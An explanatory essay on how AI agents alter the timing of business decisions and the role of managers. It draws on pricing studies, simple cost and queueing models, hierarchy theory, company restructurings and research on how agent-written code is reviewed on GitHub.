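# How AI agents change the pace of decisions and the work of managers in organisations

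## Why firms decide on a schedule, and what AI agents change

Firms make most of their recurring decisions on a calendar. A shop chain reviews its prices once a month, the finance department closes the books at the end of each month, and the board approves next year's budget in the autumn. Managers' work follows the same calendar. Staff prepare the figures, a manager reads them and asks questions, and nothing changes until the manager agrees. AI agents are programs that take a goal, choose their own steps and act through other software. They can gather information and act on it at any hour, and many copies can work at once. A company that uses them must decide how much of the calendar to keep and what the managers who used to check each round should do now. Economists, consultants and organisation researchers give different answers, and much of their disagreement is about why the calendar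 exists.

### One round of a price review

A decision cycle consists of gathering information, then preparing, approving and carrying out a decision, and finally reviewing its result. For example, a supermarket chain might review its regular, non-promotional prices once a month. The chain and its hours are imaginary, but the steps resemble those researchers have observed in real firms.

For the first six days, two pricing analysts review how products sold after last month's price changes and collect sales by product, new wholesale prices from suppliers, rivals' shelf prices and stock levels. This takes about 45 hours. Over the next five days, the analysts and a colleague from finance spend another 35 hours working out which prices to raise, cut or leave, and how each change would affect profit. On day 12 the proposals go to eight category managers, who each run a group of products such as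 drinks or frozen food and spend an hour and a half on the list. Four senior people then meet for two hours and approve it. The managers' work adds 20 hours, bringing the total to 100. Stores load the new prices into the tills and swap the shelf labels over the next two nights, by which time the figures behind the prices are about two weeks old. The 100 hours exclude the work of changing labels, which depends on how many prices change.

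This work often ends in no change. In *Decision Stages and Asymmetries in Regular Retail Price Pass-through*, McShane, Chen and colleagues followed 11,852 wholesale price changes at a large American retailer. Managers left the shelf price alone after 44% of these changes. They passed on 70% of wholesale increases but only 9% of decreases. Senior management closely reviewed every proposed change because sales at regular prices brought in 77% of revenue.

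*Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment* (Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, 2004) gives the best account of who spends the hours. The researchers spent more than 720 hours inside a billion-dollar American manufacturer that sold some 8,000 products for maintaining machinery. They recorded interviews, sat in on pricing meetings and worked out how long each task took. The firm reset its list prices once a year, in a "pricing season" that ran from about August to November. In 1997, gathering information and deciding took 5,025 hours. An information technology specialist spent 2,112 of them, the pricing coordinator 968, a financial analyst 563 and a staff assistant 422. The pricing manager spent 625 hours, the marketing manager 158 and the vice president 70. The staff who mainly prepared did about four-fifths of the work and the managers one-fifth, the same split as in the imaginary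 chain.

That firm also shows how managers divide up decision rights, the authority to make a given kind of decision without asking anyone. Salespeople could grant discounts up to a set limit. They needed their manager's approval for larger ones, and the manager had a limit too. A large discount therefore took up more people's time than a small one.

### Why the rounds are so far apart

Some of the work in a pricing round is the same however few prices change. Someone has to pull the data, run the comparisons and get the managers into a room. When such costs rise, firms change prices less often. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) compared five American supermarket chains using data from 1991 and 1992. Four of them paid about $0.52 for each price change and changed the prices of 15.7% of their products in an average week. The fifth, in a state that required a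 price tag on every item, paid $1.33 per change and changed only 6.3%. That chain had 400 products exempt from the law, and it changed their prices more than three times as often as the rest. The timings behind the cost estimates came from a company that sold electronic shelf labels and so had a reason to exaggerate, though the supermarkets' own managers had arrived at similar figures.

Labels and printing are a small part of the cost of changing prices, at least in industry. At the manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied, price changes cost $1.2 million a year, and printing and distributing price lists made up 3.6% of that. The firm mailed a supplementary price sheet every month to introduce new products and correct errors, but never used it to change a price. "We can't change prices biannually, it is not the culture here," a pricing manager told the researchers.

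Firms can add analysts' time more easily than managers' time. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for work on how organisations decide, gave the standard account of the problem in a 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post by Conversable Economist, reprints Simon's resulting design rule that a computer or a new department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it sends out. By that rule, an AI agent that sends category managers 500 price proposals where analysts used to send 50 has made things worse, however good the proposals are.

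Firms also decide on a schedule because other people need prices to stay fixed for a while. A sale on soft drinks needs advertising, displays and enough stock in the shops in the same week, so retailers and manufacturers agree their promotions in a calendar they draw up once a year, as Anderson, Nakamura and colleagues (2013) describe in *Informational Rigidities and the Stickiness of Temporary Sales*. Their data cover 2006 to 2009 and very likely come from the same retailer that McShane and colleagues studied. When commodity prices jumped in 2008, the retailer raised regular prices roughly four times as often but did not change the number or depth of its promotions. Many shelf prices were changing because of decisions that could be many months old, so a high count of price changes is poor evidence of frequent deciding. The manufacturer had a similar constraint, because its largest customers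 needed two to three months' warning before they published their own prices in January. Budgets, too, are partly commitments that other departments plan around.

Waiting also costs money. In one country where the manufacturer sold American-made goods, the dollar rose by more than 11% against the local currency before managers considered responding, and by another 5% before they added a surcharge. An analyst explained that "it was too costly to open the doors to negotiation" with the customers there.

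### How often is best

A simple model puts the cost of deciding and the cost of waiting together. Suppose a round takes F hours of work. Suppose also that a new price list is exactly right on the day the firm adopts it and then drifts, so that the daily loss grows by an amount a with every day that passes. Measure the loss in hours of work too, so that the two can be added. A firm that decides every T days spends F/T hours a day on deciding. Its daily loss climbs from zero to aT over the interval and averages aT/2. So:

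cost per day = F/T + aT/2

As the interval gets longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The cost is lowest where its slope, −F/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives a best interval of T = √(2F/a). Warehouse managers have long used a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

For the imaginary chain, F is 100 hours. If 30 days is its best interval, a must be 2 × 100 / 30², or about 0.22. Work and losses from stale prices then total 6.7 hours a day, split equally. If AI agents did all the preparation for free, leaving only the managers' 20 hours, the best interval would fall to √(40/0.22), about 13 days.

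| Work per round | Best interval | Managers' review in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours (80 preparation, 20 review) | 30 days | 20 hours |
| 20 hours (review only) | 13 days | 45 hours |
| 5.4 hours (review only) | 7 days | 23 hours |
| 7 minutes (review only) | 1 day | 3 hours |

Because the best interval between reviews depends on the square root of the work per round, removing four-fifths of the work only a little more than halves the interval. The chain's total cost drops from 6.7 hours a day to 3.0, but its managers now spend more than twice as long on price reviews as before. For daily decisions to be the best choice, a whole round would have to take about seven minutes of work, or roughly half a minute for each of the twelve managers who take part.

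These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumptions that may fail. The model treats the loss as growing steadily, but a rival's price cut can make a list wrong overnight. It treats the agents' work as free and leaves out annoyed customers and departments that have to re-plan. It also keeps *a* fixed. If competitors start repricing faster and *a* doubles, the best interval with free preparation drops from 13 days to between nine and ten.

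The most doubtful assumption is that each round takes the same 20 hours of review, however frequent the rounds are. A list that changes little needs less discussion. In the manufacturer's first season under observation, when big changes were being considered, seven people argued about strategy for three days. The next year, when the changes were small, three people settled it. More frequent rounds would mean smaller changes, and so perhaps shorter reviews.

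The supermarket figures also suggest that frequency responds more strongly to cost than the square-root formula implies. The chain under the tagging law paid 2.6 times as much per price change as the other four. The formula predicts that it would change prices about 1.6 times less often, but it changed them 2.5 times less often. If the time between rounds were proportional to cost, as these figures suggest, free preparation would bring the imaginary chain down to a round every six days. However, this evidence compares one chain with only four others, and it uses the cost per label instead of the cost per round.

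At the manufacturer, however, nearly three-quarters of the cost of changing prices came from explaining the new prices to customers and negotiating with them. Free preparation would have cut the total by only about 17%. If the best interval between rounds was twelve months to begin with, the formula gives a new one of about eleven. Zbaracki and colleagues guessed that moving to two rounds a year under the firm's existing process could more than double the cost.

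### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through other systems. A Financial Times column that The Irish Times carried in 2026 gives the examples of checking an invoice, browsing the web and sending an email. It also mentions a company whose agents forecast demand for thousands of products and monitor stock, jobs that people there had always done.

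Firms had fast pricing software long before AI agents. A pricing algorithm sets prices using a learned model or a rule, such as "match the cheapest of three rivals, but never go below cost plus 5%", and it can run every minute. Forecasting software predicts how many jars of coffee the chain will sell at a given price, and somebody else makes the decision. Most programs of either kind are not AI agents, because people have fixed the inputs, the outputs and every step between in advance.

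Unlike a pricing algorithm, an AI agent can handle untidy information. Suppose a supplier emails on the third of the month that coffee will cost 8% more, and the attached list uses product codes that do not match the chain's own. A pricing algorithm cannot use this until a person types in the new costs. An AI agent can read the email, match the codes, ask the supplier about the two that are still unclear, look up rivals' prices, work out the effect on profit and draft a note for the category manager. If the firm has given it the decision right, it can also load the new price into the tills. These tasks fill the 80 hours of preparation.

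An agent can also start work on the email on the third of the month, whereas the analysts would have left it for the next review. The benefit depends on how much notice the firm gets. Suppliers typically announce wholesale price changes 30 to 60 days ahead, according to McShane and colleagues, so a monthly review already catches most of them in time. Continuous work is more useful when there is no notice, as with a rival's sudden price cut or a surge in demand for one product.

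Agents working in parallel can shorten the wait between the data and the decision. The manufacturer's financial analyst checked proposed prices customer by customer, in spreadsheets of 8,000 lines that took two minutes to recalculate, and the analysis occasionally crashed the whole company's computers. Twenty agents can check twenty product groups at once. In the imaginary chain, gathering and preparing the data take the first eleven days of the round. If agents cut that to a few hours, managers decide using figures that are eleven days fresher. At the chain's rate of drift, this saves about 2.4 hours a day without any extra meetings, on top of the savings in the model above, which ignores the delay.

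Running many fast agents also multiplies mistakes. The column in The Irish Times warns that agents tend to fail without a crash or error message, and quotes an adviser on the future of work who runs only two or three at once. An agent that misreads the pack size on the coffee list could put a wrong price in every store before anyone checks.

### How far firms have got

The most current figures on adoption come from McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on the subject. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,719 people, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It defines agents as systems based on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with at least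 $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

Respondents judged for themselves whether their firm was "scaling" agents, and scaling in one department was enough to count. The shares for individual functions are much lower. Of all respondents, 12% reported scaled agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The share was no higher than 10% in any other function, including finance and sales. So agents do not yet make most of the decisions that firms have traditionally made in monthly and yearly rounds.

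Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. One in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, which suggests that agents' work should not be treated as free. Outside the 6% of respondents who reported large gains, only a quarter said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI. The others have presumably fitted it into their existing cycles. A working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research found a similar gap, as Diario TI reports in *Impacto financiero de la IA*. Of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% worked at firms that used AI, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over three years. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their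 percentages are not directly comparable.

The McKinsey data also give some support to Simon's worry about attention. Among middle managers and non-managers who use AI at work, 47% reported strains such as mental fatigue or being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

Much of the argument about AI agents in firms concerns the 20 hours of managers' review. Some writers expect those hours to disappear, along with many of the managers, because agents will check proposals as well as prepare them. Firms would then have fewer layers and make decisions continuously. Others expect the hours to remain and to limit how fast firms can decide, since a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. A more pessimistic group thinks managers will still hold reviews but will approve a stream of plausible proposals they have not properly read.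 Still others argue that people can set limits beforehand, such as no price moving more than 5% in a week, and review only the cases that fall outside them. Who is right depends partly on how much of a manager's review is checking that software could do, and how much is judgement or bargaining between departments. It also depends on whether people still check carefully when proposals come faster, and on whether a firm can write limits that catch its expensive mistakes. The model also leaves out who is accountable for a price that no manager saw.

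## The view that decisions become continuous and firms become flatter

At the imaginary supermarket chain, twelve managers spend 20 hours a month on the price list. People who expect flatter firms think most of that time goes on finding out what is happening and telling somebody else. A category manager, for example, reads the analysts' proposals, summarises them for the senior group and takes the group's answer back to the analysts. If agents kept the whole picture up to date and anyone could ask them about it, managers would have much less to pass on. The chain would then no longer need the monthly meeting or some of the people who prepared for it.

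### Managers as messengers

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argue for this view in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay Sequoia published in March 2026. They begin with the Roman army. A leader can manage between three and eight people, so a large army needs levels. The Romans had eight soldiers to a tent, 80 to a century, 480 to a cohort and about 5,000 to a legion. The commander at each level collected news from below and relayed orders from above. Companies adopted this structure by way of the American railways, and its trade-off came with it. Smaller teams need more layers of command, and more layers slow the news down.

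Several technology companies have tried to do without a conventional management hierarchy. The online shoe shop Zappos abolished management titles and lost many staff, and the music service Spotify gradually moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha think this happened because the firms had nothing besides managers to pass information around, and that AI can now do it.

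Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, plans and problems all leave a record. Block plans to have an AI system read those records and keep a running account of what each team is building and what is holding it up, which used to be a manager's job. A second system would build a picture of each customer from payments. If a restaurant's cash ran low before a quiet season, the system would put together a short-term loan and offer it before the owner looked for one, without a product manager having planned the offer. If the system could not make an offer because Block lacked the right product, that failure would go on a list of things to build, which would replace the usual product roadmap.

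Block would keep three kinds of job and have no permanent middle management. Specialists would build and run the systems. Other people would each own one problem, perhaps for 90 days, with authority to call on several teams. "Player-coaches" would still write code or design things while helping colleagues develop. People would still make ethical decisions and handle unfamiliar situations and cases where a mistake could ruin the company. Dorsey and Botha admit that the plan is at an early stage and that parts of it will probably break. They give no figures for how much faster Block makes decisions.

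Deloitte, which sells advice on reorganising companies, offers a more cautious version of this view in *The work chart vs. org chart*. It recommends replacing "calendar-based governance", such as a weekly status meeting, with "signal-based governance", in which software monitors a set of indicators continuously and calls in a person when something looks wrong. Its main example is closing the monthly accounts at a medium-sized technology company. Under the old process, an accountant, an analyst and a manager hand the work over five times, and the leadership gets an explanation of the month's figures after six to eight working days. Under the new one, software matches the accounts, one person investigates anything unusual and drafts the explanation with AI, and the manager reviews it once. This takes three or four days, and the time the manager spends preparing the explanation falls from two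 days to less than half a day.

The figures are illustrative, and they support a narrower claim than that decisions become continuous. The company still closes its books once a month and keeps all its staff. Deloitte limits the advice to work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and it keeps the approval step where the law requires one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Deloitte expects that if firms remove managers without putting explicit limits and records in their place, staff will start asking each other for permission informally, which is slower and leaves no record.

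Some consultants expect the opposite. In *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025), Nick South of Boston Consulting Group says that agents will replace people who do routine work, and that the layer of people directing the agents "will need to be bigger than it is today".

### What Garicano's theory predicts

The economic theory behind flatter firms predates AI agents and gives managers a different job. Luis Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, treats a firm as a way of getting problems to people who can solve them. Teaching everyone everything would be wasteful, so workers learn to handle common problems and pass rare ones up to specialists. Managers are these specialists, and because they are expensive, the firm tries to interrupt them as seldom as possible.

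A manager's span of control, the number of people who report to them, depends on how often those people ask for help and how long each answer takes. Suppose each worker meets 20 problems a week, solves 15 and passes five up. If a manager has 30 hours a week for these questions and each takes an hour, the span is 30 / (5 × 1) = 6. If spans are the same at every level, a firm with 216 workers needs 36 managers, six senior managers and one head.

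AI agents could speed up communication by writing up each problem clearly, so that a manager might need only half an hour per question instead of an hour. If each worker still asked five questions a week, the manager's span would double to 12. But the firm may then train its workers less. Suppose that teaching workers to solve 15 problems instead of 12 costs as much as two hours of a manager's time per worker per week. When a question took an hour, the training was worthwhile because the weekly cost per worker was equivalent to seven hours of the manager's time with it (five for questions and two for training) and eight without it. At half an hour per question, the cost is 4.5 hours with training and four without. The firm therefore drops the training, each worker asks eight questions a week, and the span rises only to 7.5.

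Easier access to knowledge works differently, by reducing the number of problems that reach a manager. If an agent can answer a worker's question on the spot, the worker might solve 18 problems out of 20 and pass the other two to a manager. Even if each of those takes the manager an hour, their span rises to 15 workers.

| | Problems workers solve themselves | Time per question | Span | Managers for 216 workers | Layers above workers |
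|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 75% | 60 min | 6 | 43 | 3 |
| Cheaper communication | 60% | 30 min | 7.5 | 34 | 3 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 90% | 60 min | 15 | 16 | 2 |
| Both | 90% | 30 min | 30 | 9 | 2 |

So agents that only pass information along faster would leave this firm with all three layers, and managers would decide 40% of the problems instead of 25%. This is a problem for Dorsey and Botha's argument, because their history of hierarchy is about the speed of communication, while their plan for Block also depends on people without a manager knowing enough to act. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, found that cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication also have opposite effects on wage inequality.

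In one newer model of this family, *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), managers' spans of control widen only up to a limit because some decisions still need a person. In another, *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), spans can narrow before they widen.

### A model in which agents replace managers

The model in Banerjee and Singh's *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) allows agents to replace managers as well as workers. A firm replaces a person when an agent has a lower risk-adjusted cost. This cost is the person's pay or the agent's running cost, plus λR, where R measures the risk of errors, legal trouble or reputational damage and λ is the weight the firm gives to that risk. A firm can therefore keep a person even when an agent's running cost is a tenth of the person's salary, if the agent's R is large enough.

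The model assumes that managers cost more the higher they sit and the more layers the firm has. With D layers of managers, someone *i* levels above the ordinary workers costs (1 + rD)^i times as much as a worker. The same formula applies to agents, with an r no larger than the one for people. The worked example is a professional services firm of 341 people, with 256 analysts and 85 managers in four layers, where each manager oversees four people. For people r is 0.10, so each level costs 1.4 times the one below, from $94,000 for an analyst to about $361,000 for the chief executive. For agents r is 0.02, so each level costs only 1.08 times the one below, before accounting for risk.

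The best number of layers is therefore never higher with agents than without them. If it falls, the average span must rise for the same number of workers at the bottom, because that number is the product of the spans of all the layers. Four layers with a span of four give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 analysts. To supervise the same 256 with three layers, the span must be the cube root of 256, or about 6.3. Banerjee and Singh give a span of six to eight. With three layers, the firm would need about 48 managers instead of 85.

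Banerjee and Singh's conclusion that firms become flatter depends less on their cost formulas than it seems to. They add a "layer-redundancy condition", under which any firm with more layers than the all-human optimum can remove a layer without raising its costs if agents make the higher coordinating jobs cheaper. From this assumption, it follows almost immediately that agents never require extra layers. In the formulas, each layer only makes people more expensive, so even an all-human firm would do best with as few layers as possible. The four layers that their example treats as best are therefore a starting assumption. Garicano's theory explains why layers exist, so it is a better guide to when firms might remove them.

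The model is also a weak argument for targeting middle managers in particular. On cost alone, replacing the chief executive saves the most in the example. Middle managers rank as most exposed only after Banerjee and Singh multiply each saving by a score for how feasible the replacement is, and they chose the scores (1.00 for middle managers, 0.25 for the chief executive) to illustrate the point. They acknowledge this and describe their results as conditional on the assumptions.

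### What companies say they have changed

Amazon started cutting layers of management before it gave AI as a reason. In a 2024 memo to staff, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and of ever more managers who felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. He wrote that most decisions were easy to reverse, so people should make them faster. He asked each large division to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, which means about 13% fewer managers if the number of contributors stays the same.

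In October 2025, Amazon announced job cuts and told staff that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so it needed "fewer layers and more ownership". A few days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture (quoted in Briefly's *What are Amazon's layoffs really about?*). In January 2026, Amazon cut about 16,000 more roles, again to reduce layers and bureaucracy (Amazon, 2026).

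Block and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tie the change to AI much more directly. Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40% a few weeks before the essay appeared (Munis, 2026). Coinbase cut 14% in May. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wants no "pure managers", at most five layers below the top, and small teams, some with one person directing agents (Fortune, 2026). He described the aim as "rebuilding Coinbase as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it", which is close to Dorsey and Botha's wording. But cryptocurrency prices had slumped, and the analyst Dan Dolev called the slump "probably the real reason for most of the cuts" and AI an "easy excuse", according to American Banker's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff, citing crypto slump and AI* (2026).

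Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, is a better case for the view because it was posting record revenue when it cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2026. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, sorted jobs into builders, sellers and "measurers". The measurers include middle managers, finance, legal, compliance and internal audit, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’*. Prince argues that AI can now measure an organisation in more detail than the best employees could, and says that total staff numbers will keep growing, according to The Decoder. The investor Marc Andreessen attributes such cuts in general to large companies having hired too many people, and says AI gives them a "silver bullet excuse", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

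Each of these executives had reasons to prefer an explanation about the future to one about overhiring. Their statements are good evidence of their goals but do little to show that agents made the old layers unnecessary. The executives are also an unusual group. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports that the biggest changes are still concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

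### How to test it

A firm could test this view. Suppose a rival of the imaginary supermarket chain cuts its coffee price on the seventh of the month. The chain's analysts have just finished collecting that month's data, so its response reaches the shelves around the fourteenth of the next month, more than five weeks later. If the rival had cut its price on the fifth, the response would have taken nine days. If the view is right, the chain should respond within a day or so whatever the date, and its managers should spend fewer than 20 hours a month on prices.

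Counting management layers is a poor test by itself, because a struggling firm may cut managers whether or not it has agents. Deloitte's list of measures is more useful, and includes the time from raising an issue to deciding it, the time from idea to outcome, and the number of defects and reversed decisions. A fair test would compare firms that gave coordination work to agents with similar firms that cut as many managers without doing so. It would be evidence against the view if decisions in the first group got no faster, if they got faster only because more of them were wrong, or if the old approvals came back informally.

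### The cost of checking

The weakest assumption is that checking the agents' work costs little. Banerjee and Singh include monitoring and human oversight in their model's coordination cost, which they set low for agents. In their example, a human middle manager costs $191,700 a year including risk, and an agent in the same post costs $87,800. The agent's cost is made up of a $75,000 allowance for risk and about $12,800 for running it. Only about $1,800 of that $12,800 is the extra coordination cost of putting an agent in a manager's post instead of an analyst's.

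Senior managers may instead have to check what these agents do. A senior manager in the example earns about $258,000, or $129 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, so the saving of $103,900 per post would cover about 800 hours of checking a year, or 15 hours a week. But each senior manager would have four agents to check, one for each middle manager replaced, and ten hours a week on each would fill a 40-hour week. The firm would still save about $37,000 per post, but the senior managers would have no time left for customers, staff or decisions of their own.

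Prince would presumably answer that AI can do much of the checking too, and Cloudflare's cuts are a bet on that. He counted internal auditors, who look for failures in a company's controls, among the measurers.

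## The view that human steps set the pace

Prince is betting that AI can check work as well as produce it. The opposing view is that the steps people keep will set the pace. If agents prepare a price list in an hour but twelve managers still have to agree on it, the supermarket chain has to wait for the managers before it gets its new prices. Economists call a step like the managers' review a weak link, because it limits the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

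### The arithmetic of one slow step

Suppose a company needs 20 working days to agree its quarterly forecast. Staff spend 12 of them collecting figures and drafting, and managers spend the other eight reading, arguing and signing. Agents that work ten times as fast as the staff cut the 12 days to 1.2 and the whole cycle to 9.2. Infinitely fast agents would cut the cycle to eight days, making it 20/8 = 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If people's steps take up a fraction h of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. Saving a day of the managers' time also becomes more valuable, because it makes a 20-day cycle 5% faster but an eight-day cycle 14% faster.

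That sum treats each forecast as if the managers had nothing else to do. In practice, cases wait in a pile. If they arrive at random moments and some take much longer to check than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a case spends with a reviewer, including the wait:

days with the reviewer = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per day − cases arriving per day)

If a reviewer can handle ten cases a day and receives eight, each case stays with the reviewer for an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If agents raise the number arriving to 9.5, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days, so an increase of about 19% in arrivals quadruples the delay. If more than ten arrive each day, the reviewer never catches up. With 12 arriving, the backlog grows by two cases a day and reaches 40 after 20 working days.

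Delays grow this way because a reviewer cannot use an idle morning to check cases that arrive in the afternoon, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no slack to clear a backlog. If every case took exactly the same time to check, the delays would be shorter (0.3 days with eight arrivals a day and about one day with 9.5), but they would still rise steeply as arrivals approached the reviewer's capacity. Adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut the two-day delay to about an hour. A firm can therefore solve the problem by paying for another reviewer, if it can find someone who is competent and entitled to decide.

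A firm may care less about delay than about how much more finished work it gets. That depends on how well extra machine output can make up for people's unchanged effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.25 means that if people's effort became 10% more expensive relative to machine output, the firm would shift its mix of the two by only about 2.5%. At zero, the two go together in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for the factor by which total output grows:

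growth factor = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which machine output grows, and σ is the elasticity. The weight θ is the percentage by which the total rises when machine output rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. If the two inputs have equal weights, doubling machine output gives (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, a gain of 21%. With unlimited machine output, the first term falls to zero and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, a gain of 26%. The first doubling brings about four-fifths of this maximum gain. The maximum depends heavily on the elasticity. It would be 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 700% at 0.75, and there is no maximum at an elasticity of one or more.

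### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity for software, where every stage of the work leaves a dated record on GitHub, the website that hosts the code of most open software projects. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request for the project to accept it. Someone reviews the work and merges it into the project. From time to time the project publishes a release, a numbered version for people to install.

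AI tools have entered this chain at different points. Autocompletion, which GitHub launched in 2022, only suggests the next lines as the developer types. Since early 2025, agents such as Claude Code have edited many files at once while the developer watches. Other agents, including one that GitHub launched in May 2025, work on a task unattended and submit a finished pull request.

The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers, combining public GitHub records up to March 2026 with confidential Microsoft data on who used which tool. They used a matched event study, which pairs each person who adopted a tool with a similar person who did not and lines up the pairs by week of adoption. Each partner had never used the tool, had been about equally active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Matching on the date matters because people tend to try new tools in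 busy spells, when they would have produced more anyway. The partner's figures come from the previous year because by 2025 many apparent non-users may have been using AI in private. The researchers compared each developer's weekly output with that person's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Their main estimates, shown here, cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

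| Stage | Autocompletion | Autocompletion, by the formula | Watched agents | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
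| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | none possible | about +30% |

Developers with all three kinds of tool made about 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. These figures add up effects from different groups of people, since the autocompletion users signed up in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and nobody followed the same developers through all three kinds of tool.

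To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues used only the results for autocompletion. Autocompletion helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed up the chain. They put the 228% increase in lines into the formula, used each result as the input for the next stage, and looked for the elasticity and weight that best matched the five later stages. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the work arriving from the stage below. The third column of the table shows the formula's results with those values. They match the data well, but fitting two adjustable numbers to five points is not a demanding test, and the researchers call their model highly stylised.

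If machine output has a weight of 0.75, an unlimited amount of it could raise output at the next stage by 59%, compared with 26% for equal weights. But the gain shrinks at each stage, and by the release stage even an unlimited supply of code would add less than 10%. This ceiling is probably too low, because the model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed. The researchers acknowledge that developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

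Some of the measured gains may come from busy periods that the matching missed. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan showed no lasting increase in commits. New users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of watched agents. The release figures are less reliable than the commit figures because they cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, including 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. Those 2,800 published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's watched agent and of OpenAI's Codex published about as many as before.

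A count of releases may also understate what developers achieved. A project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one and still release twelve a year. The study cannot separate the effect of a shortage of reviewers from the effect of a monthly release schedule.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps in Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline. Total use, measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps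 are worse or people have no more time to discover apps than before, and it is not possible to tell which from the data. If the second explanation is right, customers' time is the limit, and better review tools would not change that.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and that they had no data on software that companies write for their own use. They also note that agents had been available for barely a year, and people may take longer than that to find new apps. Finally, they warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their numbers may not apply to other work.

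### How agents' pull requests fare

On the whole, agents' pull requests are not piling up in front of reviewers, although they should be if reviewers are the bottleneck. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agents' requests several times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging in every quarter, though with negligible effect sizes. Many requests never wait in a queue. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 requests by agents and found that developers had merged 28% within a minute. The figure was 43% for Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot, so it depends heavily on how people use a particular product. A developer who runs Codex may well have looked at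 the result before opening the request, which is then a formality.

The queue also seems to be growing. Agarwal and colleagues found that pull requests from both people and agents took longer to merge over time. This is consistent with reviewers nearing their limit, although bigger changes or stricter projects would have the same effect.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 requests by agents to change code in popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61%, review only by other agents for 23%, and some human participation for 16%. These shares include requests that were never merged, and they miss maintainers who read a change without commenting. In projects that received requests from both agents and people, people took part in 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. The low overall rate of human participation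 therefore has more to do with which projects use agents than with special leniency towards them.

People's behaviour in those reviews differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on requests from people.

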